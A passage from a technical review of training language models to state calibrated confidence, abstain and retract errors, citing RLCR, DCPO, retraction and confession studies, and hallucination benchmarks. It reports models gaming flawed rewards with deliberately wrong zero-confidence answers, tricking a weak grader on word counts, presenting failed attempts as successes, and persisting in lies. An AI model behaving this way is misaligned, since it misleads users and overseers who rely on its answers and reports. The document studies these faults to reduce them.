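Without the bonus for correctness, an honest model earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, or −0.21 at a success rate of 0.3. It could instead get the maximum score of 0 by saying that Kalai was born on 31 February and giving that date a probability of zero.

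The size of the bonus relative to the score also matters. If the trainer doubles the weight of the Brier score, an honest answer earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when the success rate $p$ is below 0.5. The *logarithmic score*, another proper scoring rule, gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With this score and a bonus of 1, an honest answer at $p = 0.3$ earns about −0.31 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a surely wrong answer stated with zero confidence.

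Damani and colleagues prove that, in general, the bonus must be at least as large as the extra penalty that a right answer can receive compared with a wrong one at the same confidence $q$. For the Brier score, this extra penalty is $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1-2q$, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, it is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough.

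Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The second column of the table gives the success rate below which an answer certain to be wrong earns more reward than an honest attempt. The other columns show post-training accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two source texts removed at random and on a set of maths problems.

| Reward | Wrong answer pays below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | Maths, easy |
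|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier | never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 0.5 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 0.65 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The relative losses on HotpotQA are largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with zero confidence, which the grader counted as wrong.

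A flawed reward doesn't always do this much damage. Double Brier did almost no harm on another maths set, and Damani and colleagues reached 59.5% accuracy on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score, against 62.1% with Brier. But the safe version has no extra downside, so there is little reason to use a flawed one.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They sampled 32 replies per question and used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

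They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. These included both paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. A separate run used 15,000 maths problems.

The table gives the results for the model trained on HotpotQA. *Calibration error* is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained afterwards to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

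| Training | HotpotQA: correct | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other sets: correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

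*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, MIT EECS's April 2026 account of the work, reports that calibration error fell by up to 90 percent. This matches the result on HotpotQA, where the error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On the six unfamiliar datasets, it fell by about half.

The calibration error of 0.03 also overstates how informative RLCR's confidence was. A model that got 62% of HotpotQA answers right and stated 62% confidence in every answer would have almost no calibration error, and its average Brier score would be $0.62 \times 0.38 \approx 0.24$. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, so its confidence was only slightly more informative than that constant. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers better when paragraphs could be missing (an AUROC of 0.80), but the model can notice a missing paragraph in the prompt. The AUROC was 0.60 on SimpleQA's obscure facts.

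One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", wrote in its analysis that this wasn't a well-known figure in the field, and gave 25% confidence. It still made up a winner, but a 50% confidence cut-off would filter out the answer.

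The classifier compares better with RLCR than the HotpotQA results suggest. When trained and tested on maths, it had the same calibration error as RLCR (0.10) and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR caught up when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 written analyses, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Much of that loss came from stray numbers in the answer field, and adding one line to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%. For a model with a single, known task, a classifier may be the better choice because it doesn't change the answers, although it requires running a second large model.

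Asking for the analysis by itself lowered the calibration error of ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis wrote less than half as much text and had an error of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46 on the six unfamiliar datasets. The error fell on HotpotQA, the training task, because the model's accuracy rose toward the 90–100% confidence it stated almost every time.

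*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-8B trained on maths. Calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.32 on maths but rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on other tasks. A trainer who checks calibration only on the training task could therefore miss the increase on other tasks.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also found that training made confidence less reliable on maths itself. As they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence on a competition test, measured from the probabilities it assigned to its own text, rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53 across five maths sets, so by the end that confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

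### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues report that RLCR itself led to lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO on hard problems, with 32.8% versus 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, and 26.7% versus 32.0% on a programming benchmark. They prove that in an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy and the one that improves calibration partly oppose each other. The weak reward for being right at low confidence may also contribute to the lower accuracy.

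Their remedy, DCPO, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. It rewards the answer's text only for being correct, and the confidence's text only for being close to a target that combines whether the answer is correct with the share of correct answers in its group. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on maths, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and had a slightly lower calibration error (0.128 compared with 0.139).

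DCPO measures how close stated confidence is to its target by the absolute gap, which is not a proper scoring rule. If a question has a success rate of 0.3 and the target weights that rate and the answer's correctness equally, the target is 0.65 for a right answer and 0.15 for a wrong one. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones minimises the average absolute gap by always stating 0.15, because most of its answers are wrong. With a squared gap, it would state 0.30, which matches the success rate. A trainer who adopts the split could use the squared gap instead.

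The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Wang and colleagues got 65.3% on maths with RLCR and 64.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same base model. The two studies used different training set-ups, and neither result is enough to predict what another trainer will see.

### Confidence on unfamiliar topics

The averages over unfamiliar tasks don't show how large the errors were in both directions. The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model got 12% of SimpleQA right with a calibration error of 0.34, which has to be mostly overconfidence because its stated confidence could not fall far below 12%. On CommonsenseQA it got 91% right with an error of 0.30, which has to be mostly underconfidence. It seems to have stated middling confidence on both. The SimpleQA result is more worrying for hallucinations, because models invent most when asked about obscure facts.

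Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how models behave before reinforcement learning. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of replies. As with abstention, reinforcement learning can't reinforce a number that the model never states, and it reinforces a rarely stated number only weakly, in proportion to how often the model states it. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard maths set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

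Their fix is a round of supervised training beforehand:

1. Sample 50 answers to each question and compute the success rate.
2. Give each answer a target confidence halfway between that success rate and its own correctness (1 or 0).
3. Choose equal numbers of replies for each target value, so that the model practises low numbers as often as high ones.
4. Train on the stated confidence in every reply, but on the reasoning and answer only where the answer is right.

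At a success rate of 0.3, the targets are again 0.65 and 0.15, which average 0.30 across all answers. The last step leaves wrong answers out of the loss, as VeriFY does. This training, followed by RLCR, cut calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tasks, with slightly higher accuracy on both. An error of 0.18 is still large for anyone relying on a confidence cut-off of 0.9.

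Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly because models write it as text. They found that models trained with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO effectively used fewer than ten distinct confidence values, and gave the same values to right and wrong answers. Their method reserves two special tokens, reads the confidence from their relative probability, and trains it directly with a squared-error loss. The values then spread over the whole range. The software needs access to those probabilities, but it can still show the reader an ordinary percentage.

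### Confidence in words and in long answers

People usually hedge in words. Training models to do so goes back at least to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), who fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. But to score a word such as "probably", a trainer has to decide which probability it stands for.

Wang and colleagues compared two versions of RLCR, one in which the model stated its confidence as a percentage and one in which it chose "low", "medium" or "high". On maths, the labels were worse at separating right from wrong answers (an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.82), as expected with only three levels. On unfamiliar tasks, the labels also ranked answers less well, but their calibration error was lower (0.24 against 0.33). With the supervised round first, percentages did better on both measures on all tasks. It is probably best to train on numbers and have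 software convert them to words, so that a word like "probably" always means the same thing.

A single confidence number is nearly useless for a long answer. A biography with ten claims, each 90% likely to be right, has only a 35% chance of being entirely correct if the errors are independent. That figure doesn't help the reader find any false claims. Each claim needs its own confidence number, as in "She was born in Leeds (95%) and won the prize in 2018 (25%)."

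*LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write a confidence score beside each statement as it generates text, without extra samples or a second model to pick out the claims. Tan and colleagues describe one reward of this kind, which gives each sentence a logarithmic score based on its stated confidence and whether a grader judges it correct.

The trainer also has to control what the model chooses to claim. If the RLCR reward is summed over claims, every extra claim adds $p^2$, so the model can raise its reward by padding the biography. If the reward is averaged, the model can raise it by leaving out doubtful claims. Two claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 earn an average reward of 0.53, and dropping the second raises that to 0.81. The trainer therefore needs a separate reward for a useful, complete answer, and the number of claims per reply is worth logging during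 training.

### Readers and graders

A correct probability can still mislead readers. Someone may take 90% as a yes, although one in ten such answers is wrong, or take 30% as a no and discard a useful lead. Damani and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy but didn't test how people act on the probabilities. A stated probability can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is. MIT EECS points out that a model that gives 95% confidence but is right only half the time is more dangerous than one that is simply wrong, because users have no signal to seek a second opinion. Where the right cut-off is known, it may be safer for software to show "I don't know" whenever the model's confidence falls below it.

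The method also needs answers that a program can check. For their maths data, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable. Answers in words are harder to check. One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the answer key reads "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4, and exact string matching marks that answer as wrong. Over many such questions, the model learns to estimate the chance that the grader will accept its answer, which isn't quite the chance that the answer is true. A legal opinion or a summary of a disputed event may have no agreed outcome to compare $q$ with.

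## Training a model to admit an error after answering

A model that replies "I don't know" or "3 July, 1 percent" warns the user before the claim or along with it. If the model has already said without warning that Kalai was born on 3 July, the user may have copied the false date, and the model's next reply continues from text that contains it. To admit the error, the model has to judge what it wrote and then contradict it.

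Admitting an error after answering is in one respect easier than abstaining, because the model has a finished answer to check. A model asked for a politician born in New York City may be unable to predict whether its answer will be correct. Once it has named someone, it can recall where that person was born.

### Errors the model rejects when asked separately

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often models make use of this advantage without being asked. They call it *retraction* when a model immediately acknowledges that the answer it just gave is wrong. One of their question sets asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, and the other asks for the child of a little-known parent of a celebrity. They built each test from the model's own answers:

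1. The model answers the question. Asked for a politician born in New York City, it says Hillary Clinton.
2. In a separate conversation, it answers questions about that name, such as where Hillary Clinton was born.
3. The researchers keep a wrong answer only if these replies contradict it, and a right answer only if the model gets all of these questions right.
4. They put the answer back after the original question and let the model continue writing.

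The model therefore had the information to reject every wrong answer in the test. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took back only 26% of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions and 15% on the celebrity questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took back 11% and 3%, and OLMo 2 7B took back 13% and under 2%.

A model that doesn't admit an error might internally represent its answer as false, or it might represent the answer as true while writing it. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained probes on trivia and science questions with right and wrong answers, then applied them to the model's internal state just after its own answers. The probes were poor at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers it would take back. Yang and Jia conclude that retraction depends on the model's momentary belief, which often differs from how the same model responds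 when asked separately.

The probes learned from wrong answers that GPT-4 had written, so they might simply work badly on a model's own errors. An intervention makes the conclusion more convincing. The researchers took the average internal state after right answers, $\bar h_{\text{right}}$, and after wrong ones, $\bar h_{\text{wrong}}$, and shifted the state at the last token of a new answer along the difference:

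$$h' = h \pm \alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{right}} - \bar h_{\text{wrong}}) .$$

Shifting toward "right" almost eliminated retraction, while shifting toward "wrong" made Llama retract 93% of its wrong birthplace answers. However, the reported precision implies that Llama also retracted about 87% of its right ones. The intervention therefore shows what triggers a retraction but does not make the model better at choosing which answers to retract.

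Part of the problem is that the model stops writing before it can correct itself. Llama ended its sentence directly after the name 74% of the time. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, Llama took back 57% of its wrong birthplace answers and about 12% of the right ones. This didn't help on the celebrity questions or with the other two models.

Reasoning before the reply gives a model more room to catch and drop a wrong answer. When asked for a comics artist born in Los Angeles, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode generated the name Jim Lee, then the fact that he was born in Seoul, and moved on to other names. With reasoning switched off, the model answered that Jim Lee was born in Los Angeles.

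### What fine-tuning changed

Yang and Jia then fine-tuned each model on answers followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". Llama had about 1,900 examples for birthplaces and 1,550 for celebrities. The table compares each model before and after training on the same kind of question. The shares of right answers taken back are calculated from the reported precision, which is possible because these tests contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

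| Model and questions | Wrong answers taken back | Right answers taken back | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, birthplaces | 26% → 85% | 3% → 24% | 23 → 61 |
| Llama, celebrities | 15% → 90% | 4% → 10% | 10 → 80 |
| Qwen, birthplaces | 11% → 79% | 1% → 16% | 10 → 64 |
| OLMo, birthplaces | 13% → 85% | 0% → 11% | 13 → 74 |

The difference grew in every row, so the models became better at judging their answers as well as more willing to take them back. The original probes also tracked factual correctness more closely after training. Yang and Jia infer that fine-tuning gave the models more accurate momentary beliefs, and that those beliefs still control retraction. When the researchers shifted the fine-tuned Llama's internal state toward "right", it took back only 28% of its wrong birthplace answers.

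However, the training also made Llama retract almost a quarter of its correct birthplace answers, and it transferred badly to other kinds of questions. After training on celebrity questions, Llama retracted 67% of its wrong birthplace answers and about 62% of its correct ones, so a retraction was almost no indication that an answer was wrong. After training on birthplace questions, it retracted 34% of its wrong celebrity answers and 17% of its correct ones. Training should therefore include every kind of question on which the model will have to correct itself.

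Researchers can also get a model to take back errors without changing its weights. In one version, they used a separate probe to classify answers as right or wrong, and shifted the model's internal state only for answers classified as wrong. Llama then took back 74% of its wrong answers and about 17% of its right ones, the latter estimated from its precision. This is close to the fine-tuned result, but it requires access to the model's activations whenever it runs.

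### A reward for the report alone

Reinforcement learning can discourage admissions if one score covers the whole reply. Suppose a grader misses 70% of a model's errors and gives 1 point to any answer it judges correct. A wrong answer then earns 0.7 points on average if the model doesn't admit the error and 0 if it does.

The proposed remedy is to ask the model for a separate report after it answers, and to reward that report only for accuracy. Admitting an error in the report does not lower the answer's score.

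The report has a cut-off much like the abstention threshold. If a missed error costs $m$ and a false admission costs $c$, a model that gives its answer a probability $q$ of being right should take it back when

$$(1-q)\,m > q\,c, \quad\text{which means}\quad q < \frac{m}{m+c} .$$

With $m = 3$ and $c = 1$, it should take back every answer that it considers less than 75% likely to be right.

This training can fail in two ways. If the reward for the report also reinforces the text of the answer, the model can learn to give obviously wrong answers, as it can when trained on the Brier score alone. And if the grader wrongly accepts 3 July as Kalai's birthday, it will reward a report in which the model defends that date.

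Leaving admissions out of the reward is worse, because how often the model admits its errors then depends largely on chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on an arithmetic puzzle where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The starting model admitted 68% of its failures, and GRPO then rewarded it only for solving puzzles. Across 20 repeats of the same training, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In each run, the model also presented between 9% and 28% of its failures as successes.

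Random sampling during training could greatly change how often a model admitted errors. Feng and colleagues restarted training from one saved copy at the halfway point and changed only the random sampling from then on. In the most extreme of eight such tests, ten restarts ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%, though the spread was usually much smaller. Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had rejected the attempt did not further improve consistency.

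The researchers also trained the model to write "Thanks for the question." Without a rule for when to write it, the model used the phrase in 0 to 90% of replies, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to write it, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training in 19 of 20 runs. This suggests that training has to specify when the model should admit a failure. Rewarding a separate report does this.

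A trainer who can't score reports could instead apply a KL penalty to failed attempts only, which keeps the model close to its starting behaviour on those attempts. In the experiments, this made admissions much more consistent, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved fewer puzzles. The penalty helps only if the starting model already admits its failures.

### Honesty or thoroughness

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tested separately rewarded reports, which they call *confessions*. During ordinary reinforcement learning, some tasks ended with a request for a report. The model had to list the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, analyse whether the answer had met them, and mention anything it was unsure about. A language model scored the report for accuracy.

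The tests used new kinds of tasks in which models sometimes hallucinate or exploit a flawed grader. A judge with different instructions checked whether the report mentioned that behaviour. GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, already confessed quite well without the training and slightly better with it.

Researchers disagree about what the training improved. Sceptics argue that honesty training needs some dishonesty to correct, and that there is little sign of any here. Joglekar and colleagues looked through the inaccurate confessions after training and found none that left something out on purpose. They later checked the original model and found none there either. On the sceptical view, the training made the reports more thorough, or the model more competent at writing them.

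The tests used a different judge and different questions from those used in training, which makes the sceptics' first explanation, that the model had merely learned the training judge's preferences, much less plausible. OpenAI's researchers accept that thoroughness may account for the gain, but they don't rule out that the model also became more honest. They noticed that the training judge tended to give longer confessions higher scores. A longer confession contains more sentences that could count as an admission, and on some tests the model did confess slightly more often to things it had not done.

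OpenAI's best evidence for honesty is a run in which the model learned to trick a weak grader about the number of words in each line. As the model cheated more often, it confessed to a growing share of its wrong word counts, and eventually to all of them. But OpenAI did not do a comparison run without confession training. Its researchers expect the confession rate would have stayed flat in such a run, while sceptics think it might have risen anyway, because a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it. Repeating the run without the confession reward, and with a prompt that explains what to report, would do much to settle the question.

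For hallucinations, extra thoroughness may help more than extra honesty. Llama failed to retract most of its wrong answers because it stopped writing or took them to be true, and a habit of checking each claim addresses both problems. If the gain from training comes from thoroughness rather than honesty, it should disappear on errors that the model can't find by checking, and false confessions should rise along with true ones.

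### An output block reserved for honesty

A separate report might also help because training that teaches the model to bluff in its answers never rewards bluffing in the report. The model might then learn to tell only the truth there.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models to write an "honest-only" block whenever the prompt contained a certain marker, using the same honesty data as in ordinary training. They hoped that the model would write this block with all of the assistant's knowledge but none of its inclination to lie.

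Training a model to be honest inside an honest-only block did no better than training the assistant itself to be honest. Models still sometimes lied inside the block, and the training also made the assistant more honest outside it. The researchers tried to separate behavior inside the block from behavior outside it by training the assistant to lie when answering the same questions, and by giving the block a formal third-person style full of ASCII art, but neither method helped. Their best result came from training a model for honesty in the ordinary format and asking for the honest-only block only when the model was used.

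These were supervised experiments on models that had a reason to lie, so they don't rule out that large-scale reinforcement learning could separate a report from the answer. OpenAI's researchers are cautiously optimistic that it can. A simple check would be to ask the trained model for the same confession in an ordinary follow-up question. If it confesses just as well, the special format adds nothing. Until someone shows otherwise, trainers should expect habits to carry over between the answer and the report, so rewarding bluffs in the answer could make the report less honest too.

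### Errors the model believes

Suppose a model has firmly stored the wrong birthday for Kalai, 3 July. If the user asks whether the date is true, "yes" is an honest reply, so honesty alone won't expose the error. Wang and colleagues don't count genuine errors as lies because nobody could detect them using only the model.

Yang and Jia also left such sincere mistakes out of their tests, since they kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it elsewhere. After fine-tuning, Llama therefore took back 85% of the errors it had the knowledge to catch, and it would probably take back a smaller share of all its hallucinations.

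Errors that the model states in one conversation and contradicts in another are more promising, but the wording of the question affects the results. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether a transcript contained a lie. All of the models did better when the prompt presented the text as another AI's than when it asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, and observed models persisting in their lies in conversation.

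The prompts in this comparison differed in more than framing, since the simplest third-person prompt asked for a written rationale and a score out of 100, while the simplest direct question allowed only a single letter. But Wang and colleagues similarly found that quoting the transcript in a new prompt worked better than asking a follow-up question, and that telling the model it had written the quoted text brought no improvement. Quoting the transcript in a new conversation is therefore a sensible default for checking answers.

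Training models to answer a direct question about whether they had lied didn't generalize well. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on about 5,000 examples per run. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. With simple prompts and no training, the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98–0.99.

One possible reason is that a model may lack access to the causes of its own answer. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught the model that a star marks the correct option. The model then chose a wrong option marked with a star and explained the choice with facts about the subject, without mentioning the star. This counted as a lie in the training labels, but the process that produced the explanation may have had no information that the star had affected the choice.

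"I made that date up" is a statement of this kind, since it describes how the model produced the answer. "That date is wrong" is only about the date, which the model can compare with what it knows. If Hopkins and colleagues are right about the cause, it should be easier to train a model to answer "Is that date correct?" than "Did you invent it?", although nobody seems to have tested this for hallucinations.

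### Scoring false admissions

Wang and colleagues report that the model conceded an error after 77% of wrong maths solutions and 40% of correct ones, but they measured this indirectly. They let the model also write the user's next message, and this imagined user often pointed out that the solution was wrong.

Let $h$ be the share of wrong answers that a model takes back and $f$ the share of right ones. Besides the difference between them, a trainer can use balanced accuracy:

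$$h - f = 0.77 - 0.40 = 0.37, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{h + (1-f)}{2} \approx 0.69 .$$

A model that takes back every answer or none of them scores 0 on the first metric and 0.5 on the second. If the model gives a probability that its answer was wrong, AUROC serves the same purpose without a fixed cut-off.

Precision, the share of retractions that follow a wrong answer, is harder to interpret because it depends on how often the model is wrong. If a share $w$ of its answers is wrong, then

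$$\text{precision} = \frac{w\,h}{w\,h + (1-w)\,f} .$$

With $h = 0.77$ and $f = 0.40$, precision is 66% when half of the answers are wrong. When only 5% are wrong, precision falls to 9%, so about ten of every eleven retractions would withdraw a correct answer.

The formula can also make a model look better than it is. When Yang and Jia had their fine-tuned Llama answer the birthplace questions itself, 95% of its retractions followed a wrong answer. But it had answered only 8% of the questions correctly, so almost any retraction would have been justified. Based on the reported figures, it retracted about 42% of its few correct answers.

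The user's wording can distort the scores too. A user who says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" reveals which reply they expect, and a model that just gives in will appear to be admitting an error whenever its answer was wrong. For example, a model might take back 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones after a neutral question, but 90% and 60% after a question that expresses doubt. A test that includes only wrong answers would show an improvement from 60% to 90%, even though the gap between the two rates, $h - f$, has fallen from 50 points to 30.

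The test should therefore express the same doubt about right and wrong answers, and include users who ask neutrally or seem pleased with the answer. It should also ask the neutral question twice, to measure how often the model changes its answer without pressure. Hopkins and colleagues at first labelled a model as giving in whenever its agreement with the user rose after the user hinted at an opinion. A judge with access to the full record rejected many of those labels, and the researchers think many of the changes were random.

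The training data can follow the same design. It should include right answers that the model defends when a user doubts them, and wrong answers that the model takes back even though a user praises them. If users in the data express doubt only after errors, the model can get a perfect score by agreeing with the user.

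## Measuring the result and counting the cost

Every reply to a question with a known answer is correct, wrong or an abstention. Most published measures of hallucination combine the rates of these three outcomes, and different combinations can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

For example, Kalai and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA figures to compare gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small GPT-5 model, with the older o4-mini. In the table, $c$, $i$ and $a$ are the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The last column adds an imaginary model that always abstains.

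| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $c$ | 24% | 22% | 0% |
| Wrong answers | $i$ | 75% | 26% | 0% |
| Abstentions | $a$ | 1% | 52% | 100% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | $c/(c+i)$ | 24% | 46% | – |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | $i/(i+a)$ | 99% | 33% | 0% |
| Net score | $c-i$ | −51 | −4 | 0 |

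o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it got three quarters of the questions wrong. It would be the better choice only if each wrong answer subtracted less than 4% of the credit for a correct one. The net score and the share of errors both rank a model that answers nothing above the two real models. Accuracy among attempted questions is also flawed, because a model can reach 100% by answering only the question it is surest of. Trainers should therefore publish the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can compute the other measures.

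The two-point gap in accuracy between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses by abstaining, because they are different models. If o4-mini had declined half of the questions at random, it would still have got 24% of its attempts right. If it had declined only questions it would have got wrong, it would have got about 50% right. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% of its attempts right, which is close to that upper limit, so either it withheld mostly wrong answers or it knew more than o4-mini to begin with. To find out, OpenAI would have to make it answer the 52% of questions it declined.

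### Accuracy against the share attempted

A single set of shares describes a model at one level of caution. To measure other levels, a trainer can sort the questions by the model's confidence in its answers and compute the accuracy of the most confident 10%, then 20%, and so on. Plotting these accuracies against the share of questions attempted gives a curve that starts high if the model's confidence is informative and is flat if it isn't.

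Separately trained models can also supply the points. The five that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on maths with different penalties give these:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions attempted | Accuracy among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 65.6% | 95.8% |

Accuracy rose by almost five points when the model declined 6% of questions. Declining another 28% added only 2.5 points, because most of the additional abstentions replaced correct answers.

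The curve helps separate two effects of training. A model that has only become more cautious moves along its old curve, and the trainer could have got the same result by applying a cut-off to the original model. A model that has become better at recognising what it knows has a higher curve. A fair comparison therefore has the trained model and the original attempt the same share of questions.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

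*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that penalizes errors. It has 6,000 difficult short-answer questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

The main result is the net score, which counts partial answers as zero and subtracts 1 for each wrong answer. This penalty implies an abstention threshold of 0.5. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right.

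Only three of the 36 models in the 2025 paper scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues point this out, and add that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a lower accuracy, 36%.

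Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the model scored 13, mainly through high accuracy, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but third for net score.

Artificial Analysis replaced its question set in October 2026. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. The table shows scores from both versions. Figures in italics are derived from the published ones.

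| Model | Version and date | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, late 2025 | 36% | *31%* | *49%* | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1, late 2025 | *54%* | *41%* | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | v1, April 2026 | 57% | *37%* | *86%* | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, September 2026 | 67% | *24%* | *73%* | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, October 2026 | 68% | *22%* | *69%* | 46 |
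| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, October 2026 | *59%* | *5%* | 11% | 54 |

The results for the two Claude models on the old version show how the hallucination rate can mislead. Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus (24% of all questions against 31%), yet its hallucination rate was much higher. It knows more, so there are fewer questions it can't answer, but it guesses on most of those. Users who rely on its answers are better off than before, even though the model is less likely to admit ignorance when it doesn't know the answer.

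The hallucination rate can also make a weak model look excellent. In September, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small open model, as having the lowest rate of all, 1%. Of the questions it failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to only 1%, which a model can achieve by hardly ever answering.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score on the September list, with 44 against 43 for Fable 5.1. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because a score based on 6,000 questions has a standard error of about one point. Astra was outside the top three for accuracy, so it got at most 65% right and therefore at most 21% wrong. On the October list, Claude Opus 5.5 came second with a net score of 48. Its accuracy in the same setting was at most 66%, so it got at most about 18% wrong. These measurements are independent of the developers.

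Even first place depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better model only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one. The ranking of the three policies in the earlier example of 1,000 questions also depended on the penalty.

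Artificial Analysis found almost no difference between scores on the public and private questions across 86 models, so developers probably haven't raised their scores by training on the public ones. But every score depends on a prompt that encourages abstention. After the training in *ConfQA*, the rate of wrong answers was 5% with a similar prompt and 17% without it, so users who don't include one may get many more hallucinations than these scores suggest. Scores from before and after August may also not be fully comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models that month.

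### Questions without an answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models on more than 35,000 questions that they shouldn't answer as asked. In one, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the prescribed dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. Other questions contain false premises, concern events after the model's training, or have no agreed answer. The researchers made some of the questions themselves by deleting the background information from maths and science problems.

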